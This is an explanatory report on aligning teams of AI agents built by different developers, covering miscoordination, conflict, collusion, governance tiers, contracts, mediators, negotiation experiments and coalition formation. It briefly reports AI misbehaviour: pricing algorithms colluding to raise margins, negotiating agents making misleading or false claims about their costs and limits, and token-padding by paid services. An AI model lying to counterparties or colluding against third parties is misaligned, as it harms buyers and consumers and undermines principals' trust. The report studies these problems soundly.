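# Aligning teams of AI agents built by different developers with different objectives

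## What a team of agents from different developers is, and what can go wrong

A mixed team is a group of AI agents from different developers that have no training in common but must complete a task together. Such teams form wherever organisations that deal with one another each hand part of the work to an AI system, for instance in a supply chain or on software that several companies maintain. The joint task may fail even if every agent follows its own instructions correctly.

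Suppose a retailer is running low on garden chairs, and its purchasing agent asks a supplier for 400. The supplier's sales agent replies with a price and a date. Once the two agree, the sales agent sends shipping instructions to a carrier, whose routing agent picks a truck and a delivery slot. A different company built each of the three agents, and nobody has ever run them together.

Each of these systems counts as an agent because it repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools (a robot would act through a body) and observes the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a language model answering a single prompt. In the agents it describes, a large language model does the planning, and the software around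 the model turns its output into actions such as sending a message or making a payment.

The developer is the organisation that builds and trains an agent or its underlying model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who may be the deployer or someone else. The retailer is both deployer and principal of its purchasing agent, whereas a freight broker could deploy one agent that acts for many small carriers. An agent's specification is the set of objectives, instructions and limits it has received. The purchasing agent's might be to keep chairs in stock, pay at most €40 apiece, and ask a manager before committing more than €20,000. A handoff is the passing of any task, instruction or result from one agent to another, such as when the sales agent sends the shipping instructions to the routing agent.

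### Unfamiliar partners and diverging interests

Suppose the chairs arrive three days late. Perhaps all three companies wanted them there on Friday, but the agents misread one another's messages. Or perhaps the carrier earns more by waiting until the truck is full, and its routing agent did what the carrier wanted. The retailer sees late chairs either way, but the two problems need different remedies. A clearer message format would prevent the misreading but wouldn't change the carrier's incentive to wait for a full truck.

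*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a shared objective as one that leads agents to rank all outcomes identically, as two players do when they can only win a prize together. Two purchasing agents that both seek the last available truck on Friday have matching objectives but not a shared one, since only one can get it.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they truly share an objective. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a designer can in principle work out a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, and so can build the agent without knowing whom it will face. Cooperative tasks offer no such guarantee, because they often have many good solutions that are incompatible with each other. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe, provided everyone uses the same side. Such a rule is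 a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of acting or signalling that works only if all parties follow it. Commerce has many conventions, and agents that follow different ones can misunderstand each other, as when a sales agent writes 4 May as 04/05 and a routing agent reads it as 5 April.

Hammond and colleagues staged a failure of this kind with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. They trained one copy to give way to emergency vehicles by moving right, the American rule, and the other to move left, an Indian rule. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. These rates are a poor guide to present-day agents, which communicate far better. But each model was correct by the rule it had learned, so following that rule more skilfully would still have left the road blocked.

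A developer can miss the problem by testing an agent only in self-play, which pairs it with a copy that shares all its arbitrary habits. Cross-play pairs it with an agent that someone else produced independently, and two agents that both score perfectly in self-play may do badly together. Research on zero-shot coordination is about independently trained agents that must coordinate the first time they meet, when their developers have agreed on at most a general training rule. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without any prior coordination, not even a shared training rule.

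Most of that research assumes a common goal, but the companies in the chair deal do not have one. They are in a mixed-motive situation, where all of them gain from cooperating but disagree on how to divide the gain. Say the supplier can make a chair for €30 and the retailer would pay up to €40. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have €10 per chair, or €4,000 on the order, to split. If the purchasing agent holds out for €33 and the sales agent for €37, there is no sale and the €4,000 is lost, even though each agent was working for its principal.

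When a sales agent and a buying agent negotiate a price, neither knows the other's limit. A tougher demand brings a better price if it succeeds, but it also raises the risk of no deal. Hammond and colleagues attribute such breakdowns to incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not prevent them. Communication also helps less than it does among agents that share a goal. Those agents can follow a plan that one of them announces, because none would gain by lying. But a sales agent that says its lowest price is €37 may be bluffing.

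### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same or nearly the same objectives. In the chair order, for example, the sales agent might send a "deadline" that means the day the chairs leave the warehouse, while the routing agent plans for them to arrive that day.

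Conflict has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that the parties could have made better for at least one of them without making it worse for the others. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. The lost chair sale is one example, and another would be many AI assistants each booking a table at every restaurant in town and later canceling all but one.

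Collusion is cooperation that should not happen, usually at the expense of a third party. According to a published study cited by Reid and colleagues, after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. This happened even though the algorithms had no explicit channel for communicating.

Some failures fall outside this scheme. An attacker may give the routing agent false instructions, or the agent may be bad at its job, and the objectives don't matter much in either case. Hammond and colleagues cover these failures in a separate list of risk factors, including weak security, private information and feedback loops between agents.

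### Who can make rules for the whole team

How much a company can do about any of this depends on how far its authority extends. Reid and colleagues distinguish three governance tiers by the minimum common authority over any two interacting agents.

| Governance tier | Common rules | Basis for trust | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation sets them for every agent | The organisation knows each agent directly | That organisation, on everything |
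| Federated | Several organisations accept an agreement or a platform's terms | The agreement or platform vouches for participants | Each organisation on its own agents; the parties jointly, or the platform, on what passes between agents |
| Open | None that bind everyone | Verification at each interaction, or no trust at all | Each organisation on its own agents; nobody on the whole |

If the retailer owned the factory and the trucks, it would be in the singular tier, even if it had bought the three agents from three developers. It could impose one message format, read all the logs, test the agents together and switch any of them off.

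With three independent companies, those powers are split among them. The retailer still commands its purchasing agent, but it cannot read the sales agent's instructions or logs, and it cannot cancel a binding order on its own. A common format now requires either an agreement among the companies or a platform that enforces the format. The same agreement has to cover joint testing, disputes and who is liable. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because one international framework covers both. Agent commerce does not yet have such an established framework, and any framework would bind only the companies that join it.

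In the open tier, the purchasing agent finds a supplier online that the retailer has never dealt with. Nobody can compel that supplier to prove its identity, keep logs or stop its agent. The retailer can limit what its own agent may do and spend. It can also favour suppliers that have adopted voluntary standards for identity and reputation, but the infrastructure behind those standards is largely immature. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any counterparty may be hostile.

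Deployers lose control over interactions with outside agents because enforcing a rule about an interaction requires authority over both sides, and a deployer has authority only over its own agents. A company can also change tier without noticing, because the tier depends on where it deploys its agent rather than how capable the agent is. For example, a help desk built for human customers leaves the singular tier when a customer connects an AI browser to it.

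### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that an AI system acts according to the values and preferences of its principal. Agents that are each aligned in this sense may still not be aligned as a team. In the failed chair sale, both agents were aligned but their principals disagreed, so better alignment would only have made the agents reproduce that disagreement more exactly.

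Agents with compatible goals can also fail as a group. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, describe self-driving vehicles that respond differently to an alert to slow down because of road conditions. They argue that designers should aim for "agreement", meaning that agents interpret one another consistently and behave coherently as a group. They also cite work in which adding more capable agents made the group perform worse. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, also treat alignment among several agents as an organisational problem, one that involves developing shared norms and ways of coordinating as well as training each model.

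These works are a position paper and a survey, and on this point they rely on examples more than measurement. Examples are enough to show that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe team, but only experiments on agent teams can establish how often well-behaved agents fail jointly.

There is good evidence for the sceptical view that most failures of agent teams are ordinary engineering faults and call for no new theory. Reid and colleagues quote GitHub's engineers, who attribute the unreliability of free-text handoffs to "missing structure, not model capability". Reid and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that asks a booking agent, in plain prose, for flights to Sydney without specifying the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with required fields would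 have made it stop and ask. They also cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures, so most had other causes.

The objection holds for much of miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expect to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning. It is weaker when the agents belong to different companies. A form can require a deadline, but it cannot ensure that the supplier and the carrier mean the same thing by "deadline", and someone needs the authority to make both use the form. Engineers also cannot repair a failed bargain or a pattern of matched prices as they would a fault, because every agent is working as its owner intended. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable. It makes sense to fix the engineering problems first, but to expect conflicts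 of interest to remain.

### Where such teams already run

Full mixed teams are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that two patterns were dominant in mid-2026. Companies used agents internally, to write code or do research for staff, and rarely connected several of them on purpose. They also used agents to deal with outsiders, but gave those agents narrow tasks and strict limits, and often only one was active at a time.

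Agents from several organisations already interact in a few settings. Contributors to open-source projects such as OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, use coding agents from different developers on the same codebase, and human maintainers review the results. In online retail, pricing agents from vendors such as Revionics adjust prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Automated bidding in electricity markets is older and does not need language models. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, places bids on behalf of a large battery in South Australia.

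Companies already use agents for one side of negotiations like the chair order. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets, but people respond for the suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for operators including DHL and Ryder, while people still mostly negotiate for the carriers. Reid and colleagues regard negotiation between two agents as a near-term extension of such systems.

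Payment systems have begun to prepare for agents that act for customers. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them, and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made the purchase. Elsewhere, agents are replacing human customers with less warning, as consumers send their own agents to websites and service lines that companies designed for people. A company can offer those agents a separate channel but can't make them use it.

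## Measuring and settling conflicts between the owners' goals

Suppose two firms run a delivery network together, and each has an agent that forecasts demand. An agent can cooperate by sending the other firm its true forecast, or defect by using the other firm's forecast while sending back a vague one. If both cooperate, better planning earns each firm €3,000 a month. If only one cooperates, its firm earns nothing and the other firm earns €5,000. If both defect, each firm earns €1,000.

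An agent loyal to its firm will defect. If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns €5,000 instead of €3,000, and if the other agent defects, defecting earns €1,000 instead of nothing. Both agents therefore defect, and the firms earn €2,000 in total instead of the €6,000 they would earn if both cooperated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. As in the failed chair sale, making the agents more loyal or more capable would not help.

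### Finding where the loss comes from

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) breaks losses like this one into separate causes. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for what it is worth to the principals and another for what the agents pursue. The principals' loss is the highest average payoff that any outcome offers them, minus the average they actually get. For the two firms, the loss is 3 − 1 = 2 thousand euros.

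An agent may fail to serve its principal, which is a problem of control, or the agents may work badly together, which is a problem of cooperation. Either problem can come from the agents' goals or from their ability to achieve them. Pairing each problem with each cause gives four measures, each from 0 to 1. In the table, an equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action.

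| Measure | What it compares | Two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 1 for each agent |
| Individual capability | What an agent achieves with the best and worst it could have done, given how the others act | 1 for each agent |
| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that wants the best total for everyone | About 0.08 |
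| Collective capability | The agents' joint result with their worst equilibrium and the best outcome available | 0 |

Multiplying all of a firm's payoffs by ten changes the numbers but not what the firm prefers. To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues therefore centre each set of payoffs, for instance by subtracting the mean, and divide it by its overall size. The distance between two sets then measures how far the preferences differ. Individual alignment ranges from 0 for exactly opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. With the scaling used in the paper's experiments, the two firms score only about 0.08 on collective alignment, because each firm's favourite outcome is the other's worst.

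Perfect scores for alignment and capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. Guaranteeing the highest total welfare also requires calibration, which means that the agents jointly give each principal the same weight as the principals' own welfare measure does. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The first passenger's payoffs range from 2 to 4 and the second's from 0 to 6, so the second has three times as much at stake. Both cars' payoffs, however, range from 0 to 6. Even if each car ranked the routes exactly as its passenger does, the cars could cooperate perfectly and still impose a large loss on the second passenger to save the first from a small one.

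The paper's main theorem combines these measures into an upper limit on the principals' average loss, L:

L ≤ M + r × [E + (1 − CC) × G] + R

M is the loss from agents whose goals differ from their principals'. It equals 4K/n times a sum over the n principals, where each term is the strength of a principal's preferences multiplied by one minus its agent's alignment. K is a constant that depends on how the distances are measured. E is the loss from the agents' individual mistakes. G is the gap between the agents' worst equilibrium and their best outcome, and CC is their collective capability, so (1 − CC) × G is the gain they miss by failing to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. R is a remainder for poor calibration, and it is zero if the calibration is the same for every principal or if all the agents want the same thing.

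For the two firms, M, E and R are zero and r is 1. The agents stay at the equilibrium, so CC is 0, and G is 3 − 1 = 2. The theorem limits each firm's loss to at most 2, and each loses exactly 2. The whole loss comes from failed cooperation, so the firms would gain nothing by paying their developers for better-aligned agents.

Sourbut and colleagues tested the bound on randomly generated games. In one set, with about ten outcomes per game, they held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose as each measure increased. They judge that alignment mattered more than capability in these games because coordination is easy with few outcomes. Low collective alignment also limited the welfare the principals could achieve under otherwise ideal conditions. The bound held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes but became looser.

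They also estimated the measures from samples of play. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, both alone and together. Another problem for real companies is that payoffs are often trade secrets. The retailer in the chair order is unlikely to tell the supplier that it is willing to pay €40.

### Changing the incentives with a contract

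Now suppose the two firms sign a binding contract under which a firm that defects pays the other firm an amount t. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table shows firm A's payoff first and firm B's second, in thousands of euros.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| A defects | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

When B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − t by defecting, so cooperation is better if t is more than 2. When B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so t only has to be more than 1. Any penalty above €2,000 therefore makes cooperation dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other firm does. Both agents then cooperate, the firms earn their combined €6,000, and neither pays the penalty.

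*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extends this idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that specifies which actions will trigger which transfers of reward. The contract takes effect only if all the other agents accept it; otherwise, they all play the original game. The transfers always sum to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any.

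The theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, even a point that play never reaches. With contracts available, every such equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. This is stronger than what many schemes achieve, since they add a good equilibrium but leave the bad ones in place. It works because the proposer can offer the others just enough to make them accept and keep the rest, so a larger total leaves more for the proposer.

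The proof requires that the agents can observe the state of the environment and one another's actions, that the range of permitted contracts is wide enough, and that the agents cannot break a contract once it is in force. It also requires a single proposer, because the guarantee fails with several.

The single proposer takes nearly all the gain. Firm A could propose a penalty of €3,000 for defecting, plus a fee of €1,900 that B pays whether or not it defects. Both agents would cooperate, leaving A with €4,900 and B with €1,100. B would accept because it earns only €1,000 without a contract.

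### Hidden actions and broken promises

A contract can tie payments only to things that both sides can check. If firm A notices a vague forecast only one time in four, a defector pays a quarter of the penalty t on average, so t must exceed €8,000 to deter it. The defector earns only €5,000, so it may be unable to pay that much. If the checks also wrongly accuse a cooperating agent one time in twenty, t must exceed €10,000.

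Economists use the term moral hazard for this problem, in which one side takes hidden actions against the other's interests. It already affects the sale of AI services. In an example from *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025), a service charges by the token, a small unit of text, so its AI agent has a reason to write longer answers than necessary. The customer usually cannot tell how long the answer needed to be.

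One remedy is to make payment depend on statistical evidence about the hidden action. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) studies open-ended arrangements such as monthly subscriptions. The customer keeps a running score that compares how likely the results are if the provider is doing the agreed work with how likely they are if it is not. The score is valid whenever the customer checks it, and the paper shows that payments based on such scores are optimal in its setting. The customer must still know what the results of proper work look like, which is hard when the task is new.

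*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier work on contracts to agents that see only part of their environment. Allowing a wider range of contracts still raises these agents' total welfare, but the best outcome is guaranteed only when agents can see everything. The paper also includes simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. These required developing a special training method, because agents must try many contracts before they learn what each one is worth.

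None of this helps if a firm can refuse to pay. If firms share a platform, each could deposit at least t with it before their agents start work. In the open tier, where no authority covers both firms, a promised penalty depends entirely on the other firm's willingness to pay it.

### Mediators, reputation and repeated dealing

Companies can also support cooperation without attaching a price to each action. They can use a mediator, a third party that acts for any agent that hands over its decision, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. For the two firms, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both hand over their decisions, and defect for an agent that is the only one to do so. Handing over is then never worse for an agent than acting for itself. If the other agent has handed over, doing the same earns 3, while acting for itself and defecting earns 1 because the mediator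 also defects.

When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the other for defecting. Suppose both cooperate until one defects, and then both defect in every later round. The first defector gains 2 once but loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. With reputation, agents change partners, but each can see how a new partner treated earlier ones.

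*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, counted as two. The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma, in every possible pairing or group, with instructions to maximise their own points. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed plans and then voted on them.

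In the table, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the better-scoring models gradually replace the others.

| Arrangement | Average result | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' past actions | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with a longer chain of past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
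| Repeated dealing | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated dealing and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain cooperation among rational players, so the large differences in the table come from how the models behaved. Everyone defecting is also still an equilibrium in these games, so an arrangement that can sustain cooperation does not force anyone to cooperate.

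Reputation did worst, and giving the models more history made it worse. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. This is discouraging for the open tier, where reputation is often the only arrangement available, though newer models may use reputation better. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

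The contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. They also cite Jackson and Wilkie's proof that payments each player promises on its own do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is why later designs require the other side to accept the contract first.

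### Training agents towards a common objective

A more direct approach is to change the goals the agents learn. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA). In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to change an agent's parameters to improve its own result. AgA instead starts from the gradient of the collective result and adds a correction, which combines the agents' individual gradients with a term that steers training towards stable solutions of the collective problem. It sets the sign of the correction so that training moves towards stable solutions and away from unstable ones.

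Li and colleagues first tested AgA in a two-player game where each player decides how much to pay into a common fund. The best possible total was 3. Agents that each learned for themselves reached 2.32, agents trained only on the collective result reached 2.81, and agents trained with AgA reached 2.90 and split the total most equally of the methods tested. In Cleanup, a simulation where five agents pick apples but someone must also clean the river, AgA's total was about 56% higher than that of the next best method. Agents trained with AgA also won 92.64% of battles in a version of the video game StarCraft II that rewards each unit for its own damage. Each training step took almost three times as long as in ordinary training, but in the two-player game AgA needed only about a third as many steps.

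This works better for a company that trains all the agents itself than for separate firms, because training requires access to every agent's objective and adjusts all the agents together. Competing developers have little reason to allow that. The retailer's purchasing agent may also bargain less hard than the retailer wants if it has learned to value the supplier's profit. A contract avoids this problem by letting each agent continue to serve its own principal.

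### How language-model agents bargain

AI agents bargaining for different owners can lose much of the possible gain through delay, even when they reach agreement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested pairs of language-model agents that negotiated supply contracts without full knowledge of each other's position. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, and the agreements captured 95.4% of the possible gain. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. With losses from delay included, the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for the rational bargainers. A retailer that looked only at how many deals its agent closed would miss most of this loss.

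In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents given information about the other side's preferences understood it accurately but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final terms. Requiring the agents to say what they wanted in return for each concession made individual moves look more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar result for price negotiations, where better-informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more, so their information gave them no advantage.

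Agents also make misleading claims without being told to. One seller in *Used Car Salesbots?* could accept anything above $1.29, but it described $1.95 as a fair price to a buyer that did not know this limit. The price was 51% above the limit, though "fair" is arguably a matter of opinion. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller running on Claude Sonnet 5 made a more clearly false claim, that a price would not cover its costs, when the sale would have been profitable. The buyer, running on GPT-5.1, then used this claim in its own reasoning. These are single conversations, so they do not show how often agents lie.

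Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market among 69 of its employees, provides the clearest evidence of unequal outcomes. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without human approval. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

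Anthropic ran three more copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

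People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the deals made by Opus agents at 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings, and all the agents came from one developer, so the gap between stronger and weaker agents could be larger or smaller in a competitive market.

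*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models got better deals, but the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's, whereas the two mattered about equally in Project Deal. Both studies suggest that a firm with a weaker agent will tend to get worse deals, and the Project Deal ratings suggest that it cannot rely on user complaints to find out. Running the same negotiation with a stronger agent and comparing the prices would be a better check.

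### Rules of conduct, cancellation and disputes

The owners can settle some of these problems by agreeing on standards of conduct before their agents start bargaining. A rule such as "negotiate honestly" is too vague to enforce. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, uses a more practical definition of lying. It counts a statement as a lie only if the agent presents it as fact and the statement invents something (such as an approval that nobody gave), misstates the agent's own limits or alternatives, or misstates a rule. By this standard, a sales agent that can accept €30 per chair may ask for €37, but it may not say that €37 is its lowest price.

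Such a rule has to apply to both sides. If only the supplier's agent gives up bluffing, the retailer's agent can take advantage of it, and the firms face a prisoner's dilemma again. Enforcement is harder than in a benchmark, where the judge can read both agents' instructions. The retailer can't read the instructions of the supplier's agent, so it can't know whether €37 really was the limit. The firms could agree to let an independent auditor read both agents' instructions and logs if either side complains.

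A cancellation window gives owners time to undo a deal their agents should not have made. One Project Deal participant ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned, because his agent did not have to ask him before making the deal. Anthropic says the lack of human approval was not a model for real deployments. A day to cancel would have let him undo the deal with little inconvenience.

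Free cancellation should end before either side begins to rely on the deal. If firm A can cancel after firm B has sent its true forecast, A can use the forecast and escape the penalty, leaving B unprotected. Free cancellation also encourages surplus bookings, as with the restaurant tables. The firms could allow it until the first handoff and charge for cancelling afterwards. In the chair order, the retailer could then withdraw without charge until the supplier sends shipping instructions to the carrier.

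A dispute clause should specify who decides whether an agent broke the agreement, what evidence counts and who pays for the decision. If firm B would have to spend €4,000 to claim a penalty of €3,000, it will not make the claim, and the penalty gives A's agent no reason to cooperate. Making the loser pay the costs restores that incentive. The clause also needs to specify how long each side must keep its logs, so that the evidence still exists when a dispute arises. Anthropic believes that the policy and legal frameworks for AI systems that make deals on people's behalf do not exist yet, so owners have a reason to put these terms in writing themselves.

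### Choosing whose measure of welfare to use

So far, the best outcome for the two firms has meant the one with the highest total earnings, but the firms may not agree on that. Suppose they could also run all deliveries through A's depot, which would earn A €6,500 and B €500. The total of €7,000 is more than the €6,000 from sharing forecasts, but B would earn less than with no agreement. If A can pay B €3,000, each ends up with €3,500 and the disagreement is resolved. Payments do not always work, however. As Tewolde and colleagues point out, some things do not keep their value when they change hands. B might also object because of safety or confidential data, and may not accept money for either.

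Without payments, adding up the payoffs requires deciding how much each principal counts. If principals report their own payoffs, a firm can gain influence by exaggerating them. Scaling everyone's payoffs to the same size prevents this, but it also removes real differences in what is at stake, such as those between the two passengers. Sourbut and colleagues use the average payoff, whereas Li and colleagues add a reward for equality in some of their experiments. Firms can use mathematics to work out the consequences of each choice, but not to determine which one is fair.

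Requiring everyone's consent avoids the need for a common measure, since each firm only has to compare the contract with what it would get otherwise. This protects B from the depot plan but does not settle how to divide the gain. A firm that always proposes the contract can keep nearly all of it. The two firms could instead take turns proposing. If each gets €4,900 when it proposes and €1,100 when it doesn't, both average €3,000 a month.

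People outside the agreement have no say in this. Two competing sellers could use the same kind of contract to keep their prices high, and it would be a success by their own measure of welfare.

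## Choosing the team and setting who may command each agent

Owners who are willing to cooperate still have to decide which of their agents should work together. Coalition formation is the study of that choice. A coalition is any group of agents, or a single agent, and its value is what its members can achieve without outside help. Adding a member can lower a coalition's value, for instance if robots get in one another's way, so the largest coalition is not always the best.

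### Finding the best grouping

Suppose three delivery companies, A, B and C, each run a fleet of robots in the same city, and each earns €2,000 a day on its own. A and B serve neighbouring streets, so by sharing deliveries they would earn €6,000 between them. C works across the river, and C and either of the others would earn €4,000 together, the same as working apart. All three together would earn €7,000, because long trips across the river would use up part of what A and B save.

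| Grouping | Total, in thousands of euros |
|---|---|
| A, B and C all apart | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| A with C, B apart | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| B with C, A apart | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| All three together | 7 |
| A with B, C apart | 6 + 2 = 8 |

The companies do best if A and B cooperate and C stays out. They also need a stable division of the earnings, meaning one that no group of companies could improve on by working on its own. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core. C keeps its €2,000, and A and B can split their €6,000 in any way that gives each of them at least €2,000. The full team has no stable division because A and B would need at least €6,000 between them to stay and C would need €2,000, but the team would have only €7,000 to share.

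Sometimes no grouping is stable. If every pair could earn €6,000, the best total would still be €8,000, with one company left out. If A and B pair up and take €3,000 each, C could offer A €3,500 to switch and still keep €2,500. B, now alone, could then make C a better offer, and only a binding contract would stop the switching.

Three companies can form five groupings, but ten can form 115,975 and thirty can form more than 800 billion trillion. Good algorithms avoid checking them all, but exact methods can still handle only about 30 agents, according to Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025) in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*. Nobody has proved that a method can find the best grouping without looking up the value of every possible coalition. Thirty agents have about a billion possible coalitions, and each extra agent doubles the number.

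SALDAE, an algorithm by Taguelmimt and colleagues, can handle thousands of agents but doesn't guarantee finding the best grouping. It starts from one grouping, generates others by splitting a coalition or merging two, moves to the most valuable of these and repeats. For the delivery companies, it could start with all three together, worth 7, try the three ways of splitting off one company, and move to the grouping that pairs A with B, worth 8. Whenever it finds an improvement, it also checks groupings that lie between the old best and the new one. Several searches run at once, and the user can stop at any time and take the best grouping found so far. SALDAE compared favourably with leading methods on nine standard types of test problem, including disaster response and the allocation of electric vehicles, but nobody knows how far its answers to the largest problems fall short of the best possible.

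For a mixed team, finding out the values may be harder than searching through them. Companies often can't know how well agents from different developers work together until they try them, and each company has a reason to exaggerate what its own agent contributes. Adding up the values also assumes that no coalition affects another's value. If A and B's joint service took customers from C, C would earn less than €2,000 and the totals in the table would be wrong.

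### Letting devices write their own detailed rules

Deciding who may command the agents is a separate problem from choosing them. Military planners have long faced it because each country in a coalition brings its own machines and its own rules for using them. From 2016 to 2021, DAIS ITA, a research alliance of American and British government bodies, universities and companies, studied how such machines could share work without a common owner.

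Its researchers developed generative policies. A policy here is a rule about what a device may do, such as which partners may see a drone's video. People set the high-level limits, and the device works out the detailed rules as circumstances change. One practical reason for this, given in *The Generative Policy Approach for Dynamic Collaboration in Coalition Environments* (Verma, Bertino and colleagues, 2018), is that people who can write security rules for every device are hard to find when a surveillance mission borrows equipment from several partners.

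According to *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), human operators need to give each device a description of the other devices it can expect to meet, including their relevant attributes, and a generator that determines what kinds of rules it can write. The generator might be a template such as "share video with [partner] if our trust in them is at least [number]". When a device joins, leaves or changes its role, the others use their generators to produce new rules.

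*Generative Policies for Coalition Systems* (Bertino, Russo and colleagues, 2019) presents a more flexible generator. A grammar defines every rule the device could write, a set of constraints removes the unacceptable ones, and the device learns from examples which of the remaining rules to adopt. People can read the adopted rules, which makes them easier to check than a neural network. *Policy Generation for Edge Devices in Coalitions* (DAIS ITA) describes a demonstration in which devices learned from the behaviour of nearby devices without any connection to a base. This is useful where communications are poor, but devices could also copy bad behaviour, so the constraints have to be tight enough to exclude dangerous rules.

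### A coalition of three partners

DAIS ITA tested these ideas on an invented coalition of the US, the UK and Kish, a fictional non-governmental organisation. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (Cunnington, White and de Mel, 2019) describes two of the coalition's missions. In one, the partners track a person of interest. In the other, they resupply troops in a city. A civilian contractor provides a convoy, another partner guards it, and drones make regular deliveries. The partners lend one another drones, cameras, databases and face recognition models.

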